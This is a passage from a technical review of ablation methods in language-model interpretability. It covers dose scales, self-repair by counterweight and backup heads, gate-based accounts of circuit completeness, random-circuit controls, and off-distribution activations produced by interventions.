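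The model responds the same way when heads are damaged but still running. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the small model to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### A scale for partial and full ablations

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured how models responded to several strengths of ablation. They asked four instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.

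In each model, much of the verdict depended on one or two MLP neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core. Replacing the core's activation with its activation from the partner statement cut the margin by 53–57%.

To define the dose, let a be a core neuron's activation on the current prompt and a′ its activation on the partner. Let m be their midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Holding the neuron at a value v then amounts to a dose of

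λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

At λ = +1 the neuron has its normal value, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, so its signal is inverted. This scale differs from the 0-to-1 dose introduced earlier. Moving a fraction k of the way to the partner's value gives λ = 1 − 2k.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and its mean over the dataset is 4.5. The usual replacement values then give these doses:

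| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | +1 |
| midpoint (4) | 0 | 0 |
| partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| dataset mean (4.5) | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| zero | −2 | +2 |

Zeroing the neuron pushes its signal well past inversion on the true statement and makes it stronger than normal on the false one. The mean is close to neutral here only because the two activations are far apart. If they were 5 and 4.6, the same mean would give a dose of −1.5 on the true statement. In the actual data, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. Resampling gives a dose near +1 if the value comes from a statement of the same kind and near −1 if it comes from the opposite kind, so the average dose can be neutral even when few individual doses are.

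In all three methods, therefore, the dose varies from prompt to prompt, and the experimenter does not choose it. This may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, although their experiments on general text had no paired prompts from which to compute a dose.

### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later parts of the model contributed at each dose. They did this for individual "directions", each a single MLP neuron or a small part of what a head or MLP writes to the residual stream. They held the core at dose λ, replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, whose core was held at the same dose, and recorded how much the margin fell. The fall, E(λ), is positive if the direction supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it.

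Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, most directions approximately followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The term "own" is what the direction contributes when the core's signal is gone, and it takes separate values for true and false statements. The slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction is a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes that signal.

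Suppose a counterweight has own = −0.2 and γ = −0.7, the core contributes 2λ, everything else contributes 2.2, and the contributions add.

| Dose λ | Core | Counterweight | Everything else | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2.0 | −0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| −1 | −2.0 | +0.5 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Removing the core's signal takes away 2.0, but the margin falls by only 1.3. The counterweight's slope stays the same throughout, although an experimenter who saw only the first two rows might conclude that something had changed to compensate for the other 0.7. The counterweight's contribution always has the opposite sign to the core's, so it lowers the margin at λ = +1 and raises it at λ = −1.

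One neuron in Gemma-2-9B behaves much like this. Between the normal model and full inversion, its contribution rose from −1.42 to +0.47 on true statements and from −0.72 to +0.61 on false ones. The strongest counterweights in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B had also changed sign by full inversion, though the one in Mistral barely did. The strongest one in Qwen2.5-7B still opposed the answer at full inversion, but less than before.

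### How well the line holds

Of the 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variance at the new doses in Mistral-7B, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama-3-8B and Qwen. Replacing the separate "own" terms with a single shared term made the predictions for Mistral worse than guessing each direction's average.

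The test doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted the responses reasonably well. Straight segments joining neighbouring measurements predicted them better than the single line did, and a quadratic curve was better still. The response is therefore slightly curved, though a straight line approximates it well.

The model's weights give some independent support. For each direction, Ahmad and colleagues computed how closely the vector the core writes aligns with the weights through which the direction reads the residual stream. This alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ, depending on the model. It does not predict the sign of γ, and it tracks the direction's contribution in the normal model about as well as the slope.

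They repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the known circuit lie in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The five backup heads among the seven had slopes totaling about −0.31. Two other backup heads barely responded, and the second negative name mover, 11.10, had a clearly curved response.

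These results cover one true/false task and one small circuit. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" or "fake". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about models in general, and the sample may miss compensating components without a readable role. Past full inversion, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on the line.

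### What a reversal with dose would mean

These results suggest, though Ahmad and colleagues do not claim it, that a partial dose is unlikely to do more harm than a full one when responses are nearly linear. If every contribution is a straight line in λ, so is their sum, and removing half the signal does half the damage. With slight curvature, removing more of the signal still does more damage. If the margin is b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ², with b₁ positive, its lowest point falls between λ = −1 and λ = +1 only if b₂ is more than half of b₁. When a partial dose does more harm than a full one on average over many prompts, there are three likely causes.

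The first is that some doses lie outside the natural range. Scaling an activation towards zero may push the signal past full inversion on some prompts and strengthen it on others, as in the earlier example. Leaving the range can cause a reversal but does not always do so. On true statements in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the average margin kept falling as the dose rose to four times the full swap, though in Gemma and Qwen each further step lowered it less.

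Another cause is a threshold or other strongly nonlinear response, which can produce a reversal even within the range. In the earlier example, the next layer squares a component's output of 1 or −1. Swapping one value for the other does no harm, but replacing either with the midpoint, 0, does.

The third is interaction between several units, which *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports in the IOI circuit. As the dose moved from normal to inverted, the contribution of head 11.10 first fell and then rose, and the quadratic term was 2.6 times the linear one. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 11.10 was receiving much of the core's signal through head 10.7, which was itself changing. When they added 10.7 to the core and dosed all three heads together, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear. An experimenter who finds a reversal can run the same check by also controlling the suspected intermediate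 unit.

### Standing slopes or backups that switch on

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases a push that was already there. In the older account, a backup lies dormant until the main component fails. Gong and colleagues define a backup as perfectly dormant if ablating it has no effect in the intact model. They prove that single-component scores measured in the intact model can fail to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant component.

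The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A component with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the normal model. With own = +0.3 and γ = −0.1, a head contributes 0.2 normally and 0.4 at full inversion, as expected of a backup that always helps a little. One Mistral neuron has a fitted line with own = 0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the normal model and about 0.19 at full inversion. Comparing only those two states would make it look like a dormant backup, but its contribution starts to rise as soon as the weakening begins.

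Some evidence suggests that backups respond to error that earlier components leave uncorrected. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. This fits their speculative proposal that many components correct whatever error remains in the model's current prediction, and stop when an earlier component has already corrected it. But the signal that error remains could fade gradually, which would also produce a slope.

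If the component acts like a switch, the response should stay flat for small changes near λ = +1 and rise only past some level, whereas a response that already slopes at λ = +1 should change immediately. Ahmad and colleagues found that the average responses changed fairly steadily as λ went from +1 through +½, 0 and −½ to −1, which is evidence against a single threshold shared by all prompts.

A steady average response does not rule out sharp thresholds that vary between prompts. If each prompt switches sharply at its own level, and these levels are spread evenly over the range, the average is a straight line. A decisive experiment would trace the response on individual prompts, using many small amounts of ablation near the normal value, and would choose the compensating components by how they react to ablation instead of by how easy their weights are to interpret. Ahmad and colleagues accept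 that a component with almost no slope in the normal model that becomes active under ablation would contradict their account, and that their results do not rule out such a component.

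## Testing sufficiency and necessity, and reading a disagreement

A circuit can pass the keep-only test and fail the removal test, or the reverse, and which test it fails is evidence about how the circuit connects to the rest of the model. Each test also has a counterpart that restores clean activations in a corrupted run instead of corrupting a clean one. The table shows the expected result of each of the four tests.

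| Starting run | Change the circuit | Change the complement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, insert corrupted activations | Removal test: behaviour should fail if the circuit is necessary | Keep-only test: behaviour should survive if the circuit is sufficient |
| Corrupted prompt, insert clean activations | Behaviour should return if the circuit is sufficient | Behaviour should stay absent if the circuit is necessary |

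Two tests of the same property can give different results because each fixes the activations of one set of components and lets the rest change in response. In the removal test, the complement changes, so backups can take over. In the keep-only test, the circuit changes, and it has to work with corrupted inputs from the complement. Restoring the circuit is an easier test to pass because the complement can help carry the clean signal.

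Restoring the complement is the hardest of the four to interpret, because the clean activation of any component after the circuit already contains the circuit's result. For example, restoring a late MLP that normally takes the name movers' output as input could bring back the right name, even if the name movers alone had identified it.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace many of these disagreements to three ways a component can combine its inputs. They built each one in a one-layer model with two heads, A₁ and A₂. In the table, 1 means a head is running and 0 means it is ablated. In the ADDER version, A₁ contributes 1 and A₂ contributes 1.5.

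| A₁ | A₂ | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Corrupting starts in the top row, with both heads on, and switches one off. The AND output drops to 0 whichever head is switched off, so both heads look important. The OR output stays at 1, so neither head looks important. Restoring starts in the bottom row, with both heads off, and switches one on. The OR output then rises to 1 whichever head is switched on, while the AND output stays at 0. The ADDER output changes under both corrupting and restoring.

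Some corrupting searches still find part of an OR gate. ACDC tests A₁ and deletes it permanently because the output doesn't change. When it then tests A₂, the output drops to 0, so it keeps A₂. If it had tested A₂ first, it would have kept A₁. Methods that learn which connections to keep also end up with one of the two, depending on their starting values. Methods that estimate each effect from a slope find neither, because they score every connection with all the others intact. In a restoring search, these three kinds of method have the same trouble with AND gates.

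Chen and colleagues combine the gates in a small example. A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, and A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate. The final output is the sum of the two gates' values, which is 2 in the intact model.

| Circuit | Output with only the circuit running | Output with the circuit removed |
|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 1 | 0 |
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 2 | 0 |

The smallest circuit that reproduces the full output needs both AND inputs but only one OR input. The smallest circuit whose removal reduces the output to zero needs both OR inputs but only one AND input. Searching for the smallest circuit that passes one test therefore tends to produce a circuit that fails the other.

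Chen and colleagues call the second property completeness and measure it with the removal test. This is weaker than requiring the circuit to include every component that contributes. The circuit A₁, A₃, A₄, for example, gets a perfect removal score, yet it lacks A₂ and cannot produce the AND gate's output. Chen and colleagues also count the connections from the two gates to the final sum as part of the circuit. Cutting those two connections alone would take the output to zero, so the contrast appears only if the circuit has to be chosen from the four inputs, as in the table.

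### Searching in both directions

To recover all three gates, Chen and colleagues run an existing search method in both directions and combine the results. They label a connection AND if only corrupting finds it, OR if only restoring finds it, and ADDER if both do.

They tested this on GPT-2 small with three search methods, three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections, and the results fit the gate analysis. At equal size, removing a combined circuit did more damage than removing one found by corrupting alone. On the keep-only test, combined circuits did about as well as those found by corrupting alone for ACDC and the mask-learning method, and better for the slope-based method, which misses OR gates entirely when it only corrupts. Circuits found by restoring alone did worse on this test.

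The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections that differed between pairs of circuits. For IOI circuits of 5,000 connections, corrupting alone produced about 127 more differences per pair than the combined search when both used ACDC, and about 510 more when both used the mask-learning method. If a search has to pick one input from each OR gate, some of this variation is arbitrary, so two runs can find different circuits without either being wrong.

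To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component on IOI. Removing a second AND connection added little damage, removing a single OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than removing one. The two-connection results are more informative because the single-connection results follow partly from how the labels were assigned.

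The labels also matched the heads' functions in the published IOI circuit, which the search did not use. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions. For example, a head that attends to the token after an earlier occurrence of a token needs input both from heads that detect the repetition and from heads that attend to the previous token. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function.

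The proportions of the gates are less reliable. If the corrupting search returns many more connections than the restoring search, some ADDER connections will appear only in the larger circuit and be mislabeled AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of connections. Even so, ACDC found nearly equal numbers of the three types, while the mask-learning method found mostly ADDER connections on the same tasks.

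### What the gates leave out

Chen and colleagues state that any circuit is a combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates, but none of these gates can represent inhibition. Switching on an input never lowers a gate's output, so a network built only from these gates is monotonic and could not produce the reversals described earlier.

Suppose a component outputs 1 only if A₁ is on and A₂ is off. When both are on, the output is 0, and only corrupting A₂ raises it to 1. When both are off, the output is also 0, and only restoring A₁ raises it to 1. The combined search would find both inputs but wrongly label A₂ as AND and A₁ as OR.

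Recording the sign of each change in the output would reveal the mistake, because corrupting an input to an AND gate never raises its output. Searches that measure only the distance from the original output, such as with KL divergence, discard that sign.

### Two kinds of redundancy

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) places the problem in a longer debate about causation. On the counterfactual view, which most ablation experiments rely on, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In a standard problem case for this view, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together and either alone would have broken the bottle, neither seems to be a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. They call it preemption if Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first and Billy's would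 have broken it a moment later.

Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. He acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Parallel components usually have additive effects, so removing one measurably reduces their combined effect. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small may be examples of simultaneous overdetermination, but whether a connection is labeled OR depends on the search method.

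The distinction between overdetermination and preemption affects which test can find the redundant component. If two inputs to an OR gate are both fully active on the clean prompt, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, so restoring is a good test for overdetermination. It is a poor test for preemption when the backup writes very little while the main heads are working, because the backup's clean activation then contains too little to bring the behaviour back.

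Mueller recommends supplementing ablation with a stronger intervention, injecting a high activation into a component that is currently inactive. The component then counts as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or if injecting a high activation into it produces the behaviour. This could reveal a silent backup, but it could also attribute to a component an effect it never has in practice, because the injected value may be one the component never reaches on its own.

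### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues look for backups by first removing the main components, then checking which of the remaining ones have become important. The table breaks down their IOI result, discussed earlier, in which the intact model had a logit difference of 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of the drops from ablating each alone | Drop from ablating all together |
|---|---|---|
| three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
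| eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either the name movers or the eight backups has little effect while the other group is intact. About half of the logit difference remains even without both groups, so these eleven heads don't account for all of it. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the 133 other heads rose by a similar amount, from −0.77 to 0.39.

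To prove that scores from the intact model can miss a dormant backup, Gong and colleagues use a model in which the strength of the right answer is

q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 if the main components are present and 0 if they are removed, and b is the activation of a backup. A second component, n, has no connection to the output. Both b and n equal 1 in the intact model. With q = 1 the expression is 1 whatever b is, so ablating b has no effect and the slope with respect to b is zero. Exactly the same is true of n. No score computed from a component's activation, slope and individual ablation effect can separate them. With q = 0 the expression becomes b, so ablating b removes the answer and ablating n still does nothing. For values of 0 and 1, this expression is the OR gate again.

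Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main set S already ablated. Let v(t) be the change in the logit of token t when the experimenter ablates the head, p(t) the intact model's probability for that token, and v̄ the average change weighted by p. The size of the effect is

E = Σ p(t)(v(t) − v̄)², summed over all tokens and averaged over prompts.

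The head's score is E with S ablated minus E in the intact model. The subtraction filters out heads that were already important in the intact model. Scoring the 141 candidates on IOI requires only 283 sets of model runs.

Gong and colleagues judged the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941. The best standard score from the intact model, which uses gradients, reached 0.665, and ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, reached 0.758. Because only eight of the 141 heads are backups, a ranking can have a high AUC even if several other heads rank above some of the backups. Here, four of the eight backups were among the first eight heads.

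They also checked that the result depends on which heads they remove first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and effect on the output. When they removed those sets first, the average AUC was 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

However, real backups are not entirely hidden in the intact model. Each head's attention from the last token to the right name identified them with an AUC of 0.96, without any ablation. That measure only works if you already know what a name mover does, but it shows that the proof's limit applies to common scores and not to every possible measurement.

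### Completing the circuit

Finding backups is useful if adding them makes the circuit respond to damage as the model does. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both a circuit and the full model, and measured the circuit's incompleteness as the gap between the two falls in logit difference. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 after they added the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation. It was 0.50 when they added eight random heads instead, and 0.30 for the published circuit.

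This measure cannot confirm that the added heads are the right ones. The smallest gap, 0.18, came from adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal, and only one of them is a documented backup. A more direct comparison also gave a modest result. Removing the name movers and the eight selected heads produced logit differences that were on average 0.99 away from those produced by removing the name movers and the documented backups. When random heads replaced the selected ones, the average distance was 1.24.

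The method needs a main set to start from. Gong and colleagues had documented backups to check against only for GPT-2 small on IOI. Elsewhere, they measured how much each head contributed to the repair by preventing that head from responding to the removal. The correlation between this measure and their score averaged only 0.12 over four mechanisms, though it was positive in 11 of 12 cases.

A contributing component can also look unnecessary for reasons other than redundancy. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one component in a network can strongly affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output.

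A circuit built only from effects on the output can therefore omit the steps that explain it. Mueller revisited a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The circuit included a feature (a learned direction in the model's activations) representing "the next item", but nothing that led up to it. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, he found a chain from detectors of individual numbers to detectors of number lists, and then to detectors of increasing sequences. Removing these earlier parts and measuring only the output would not have shown that they belonged to the explanation.

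### Testing published circuits against random ones

Whether a removal score of 60% is impressive depends on the scores from removing other parts of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns such comparisons into statistical tests and applies them to two circuits from compiled Tracr models and four from trained models: IOI, year completion, Docstring, and induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the prompt.

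They began with three strict tests.

| Test | What a circuit must do to pass | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | outscore the full model on about half of the prompts | both compiled circuits |
| Independence | leave a complement whose scores are unrelated to the full model's | both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | contain no connection that matters as little as one added at random | both compiled circuits, induction, Docstring |

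The IOI and year-completion circuits failed all three tests. Failing the equivalence test may reflect only a small error, because the result depends on which score is higher, not on the size of the difference. A circuit that is always 1% too weak fails, while one with large errors passes if it is too strong as often as it is too weak. A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no difference and no dependence, respectively, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

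The circuits did much better against random circuits. For each comparison, the researchers generated 100 random circuits by adding random paths from input to output until each one reached a chosen size. The IOI and year-completion circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The induction and Docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%.

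To test necessity, Shi and colleagues compared removing each circuit with removing a random one of the same size. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did significantly more damage than removing random sets drawn from outside it. When the random sets could come from anywhere in the model, including the circuit itself, removing the Docstring circuit no longer did significantly more damage.

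They then made the random sets larger and found, surprisingly, that for IOI and year completion, ablating the entire model changed the score less than ablating only the circuit. This happened when the replacement values came from a corrupted prompt, but not when they were zeros. Spoofing is a plausible cause. With only the circuit ablated, the rest of the model combines information from two different prompts, and this conflict disappears when every activation comes from the corrupted one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough on its own to judge it.

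In their minimality tests, Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the connections in the year-completion circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, without losing faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they deleted connections, and they mention the negative name movers as an example of what could cause this.

### Induction heads and matched controls

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, August 2026) shows why removal tests need random controls and how those controls can fail. Wang gave six models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and used the difference in loss between the two blocks to measure how much each model gains from copying. In each model, Wang identified the five heads that attended most strongly to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Wang separately used the weights to group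 strongly connected heads, then selected the group containing most of these five.

The table gives the percentage of the copying gain that mean ablation destroyed. The controls are random sets with as many heads as the whole group. One kind also matches the group's number of heads in each layer, and the other contains only heads from outside the group.

| Model (heads in group) | Five induction heads | Group without them | Whole group | Random, same layers | Random, outside group |
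|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (30) | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium (47) | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large (184) | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M (32) | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M (25) | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B (443) | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Removing the five heads never eliminated copying, and in two models it had little effect. Wang attributes this to compensation by other heads. Part of the variation may have a simpler cause. Five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in GPT-2 large, where many more heads may do the same work even when none are removed.

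The controls for GPT-2 small are convincing because the difference is so large. Ablating random sets of five heads destroyed 0.5% of the gain at the median and 1.4% at most, compared with 60.8% for the induction heads. The ranking alone would be weak evidence, since Wang drew only five random sets for each comparison and an arbitrary set would beat all of them one time in six.

Removing parts of the group separately shows the same kind of interaction as the IOI backups. Removing one head that attends to the previous token destroyed only 1.9% of the gain. Removing the 24 other heads outside the top five destroyed 13.5%, less than the 36.1% destroyed by one of their random controls. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, while no random set of that size destroyed more than 3.5%. An experimenter who tested only the 24 heads would have had no good reason to include them.

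In other models, the controls show problems with the test. Removing 32 random heads from GPT-Neo destroyed most of its copying, so the 101.3% for the group is weak evidence about those particular heads. In Pythia 2.8B, the group fills more than half of many layers, so a control with the same number of heads in each layer had to reuse 222 of the group's 443 heads. Its 90.5% is therefore not a fair comparison. The control from outside the group avoids this overlap but doesn't match the group's number of heads in each layer.

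It also helps to measure something that the removal should not affect. Removing the whole group raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats in GPT-2 large, compared with 0.51 nats in GPT-2 small. The effect on copying in GPT-2 large was therefore part of much broader damage.

### Reading the two scores together

With the keep-only and removal scores on the common scale defined earlier, their difference has an exact meaning:

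keep-only score − removal score = (v(C) + v(M∖C) − v(M) − v(∅)) / (v(M) − v(∅)).

The numerator is the pair interaction defined earlier, with the circuit and its complement as the two components. It is zero if their contributions are additive, positive if they behave like inputs to an OR gate, and negative if they behave like inputs to an AND gate. In the example by Chen and colleagues, the circuit A₁, A₂, A₃ scores 100% on the keep-only test and 50% on the removal test, while A₁, A₃, A₄ scores 50% and 100%.

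This only works if both tests use the same prompts, replacement values and averaging method. Equal scores do not rule out interactions, because interactions can cancel. For example, the circuit A₁, A₃ splits both an AND gate and an OR gate, and their interactions cancel to give 50% on both tests.

The table lists likely causes for each pattern and a test that would help to separate them.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
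|---|---|---|
| Sufficient but not necessary | The complement contains a parallel route or a backup | Remove the circuit, find the components whose effects grew most, then remove those as well |
| Necessary but not sufficient | The circuit lacks an input that it depends on; the keep-only test disrupts the circuit; or removal does general damage | Remove random sets with the same size and layers, and measure an unrelated behaviour. If the circuit stands out, restore it in a corrupted run |
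| Both | The circuit is right; it is so large that it includes nearly everything; or errors cancel across prompts | Compare it with random circuits of the same size, and check the gap on each prompt |
| Neither | The components are wrong; many components share the work; or the circuit contains parts of both AND and OR gates | Compare it with random circuits. If it beats them, search in both directions and see whether both scores rise |

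## Checking whether the ablated model is off-distribution

An ablation removes information, but it can also put the rest of the model into a state that never occurs on real text. Researchers call such a state off-distribution, and they use "divergence" for the departure from natural activations. Divergence can make a good circuit fail a faithfulness test because its inputs are abnormal, or let a bad circuit pass by using a mechanism that the intact model never uses.

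### Normal values in an abnormal combination

Suppose two activations, x and y, each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. On one prompt they are (1.5, 1.5), and on another they are (−1.5, −1.5). Replacing x on the first prompt with its value from the second gives (−1.5, 1.5). Each value is ordinary on its own, but the model almost never produces them together.

The usual check is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the natural mean, relative to how much natural activations vary in that direction. For an activation h, with natural mean μ and covariance matrix Σ,

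d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

For two standardised activations with correlation ρ, this becomes

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²).

The original point (1.5, 1.5) has d² = 0.45/0.19, or about 2.4, and the swapped point has d² = 8.55/0.19 = 45. If the natural activations follow a normal distribution, about 31% of them lie at least as far out as the first point, and fewer than one in a billion lie at least as far out as the second. Checking x and y separately would give the same result for both points.

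The average d² of natural data in n dimensions is n, so an ablated activation's d² means little unless it is compared with the distances of held-out natural activations. Estimating Σ also requires more prompts than dimensions. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions at each token position, and the outputs of its 144 heads together have 9,216.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swaps like this one can land outside a natural region of almost any shape. A region contains the result of every possible swap of coordinates only if it contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take individually. If the region is also convex, it has to be a box with sides parallel to the axes. In a disc of radius r centred at the origin, for example, combining the first coordinate of (r,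 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. The theorem shows that some swaps leave the region, but not how many do or how far they go.

The same reasoning applies to whole components if we treat each head's output as one block of coordinates. A resampled head output is natural on its own because the head produced it on a real input, but it may not fit with the other heads' outputs.

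### Why keep-only tests disturb the model more

If we ignore token positions, a removal test of the IOI circuit replaces 26 of GPT-2 small's heads, and a keep-only test replaces the other 118. If each replacement shifts the residual stream by a similar amount in an unrelated direction, the total shift grows with the square root of the number of heads replaced, so it is about twice as large in the keep-only test. If the shifts share a direction, they add up directly, and the total is about 4.5 times as large. The imbalance is far greater for circuits that contain 1–2% of the model's connections.

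It also matters which components receive the off-distribution inputs. A removal test sends them to the complement, while a keep-only test sends them to the circuit, whose output the experimenter is trying to measure.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that zeroing 71–95% of the connections cut accuracy to 0.5% or less in models with at least 410 million parameters, while replacing activations with means left accuracy at 14–68%. The paper attributes the collapse to off-distribution activations, though zeroing also erases constant signals that the circuit may need. Oskin's keep-only results, described earlier, also depended heavily on the replacement value, but the removal results hardly did.

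This pattern has one exception, which Shi and colleagues' IOI results illustrated earlier. If every replacement value comes from the same corrupted prompt, ablating the whole model no longer mixes two prompts, so it can do less damage than ablating only the circuit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measured this effect on IOI with 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

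### Interactions grow with distance

The same paper explains why mixing two distant states makes an ablation result hard to interpret. It applies the pair interaction defined earlier, with the sign reversed, to one component and everything that bypasses it. The result, INT, is the gap between the component's effect when the rest of the model is clean and its effect when the rest is corrupted. If δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component's output and in the bypass, then

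|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · K,

where K is the greatest curvature of the downstream computation between the four combinations of clean and corrupted values. Halving both changes cuts the limit to at most a quarter, and if the downstream computation is a straight-line function, there is no interaction at any distance. For six IOI heads, the measured interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the experimenters moved the head's activation.

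These interactions can be as large as the effects themselves. Restoring name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the two kinds of measurement gave almost identical rankings of GPT-2 small's heads, with a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Compiled models are poorly suited to studying the problem, because 99 of the 129 Tracr programs tested had no measurable interactions.

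A large interaction doesn't prove that the model is off-distribution, because two heads in a chain will interact even if every state is natural. Also, the formula uses the distance from the clean activation to the patched one, not the distance from the patched activation to the natural region.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured divergence for three methods that change activations in language models:

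- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two kinds of prompt to an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a dictionary of learned features, and the rebuilt version goes back into the model.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction in activation space such that swapping the value along it between two prompts changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

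For all three methods, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural samples differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't invalidate them, because some divergence is harmless.

The clearest harmless case is a change that later computation ignores. If the next weight matrix is W and the change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. More generally, let ψ be the computation that follows and X a set of natural activations. The harmless changes then include

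N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X},

which they call the behavioural null-space. For example, if later layers use only the sign of an activation, moving it from 2 to 3 has no effect, even if 3 never occurs alongside the other values present. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim. A change with Wv = 0 can still alter what individual neurons contribute, as long as those alterations cancel, so it could spoil a claim about one neuron.

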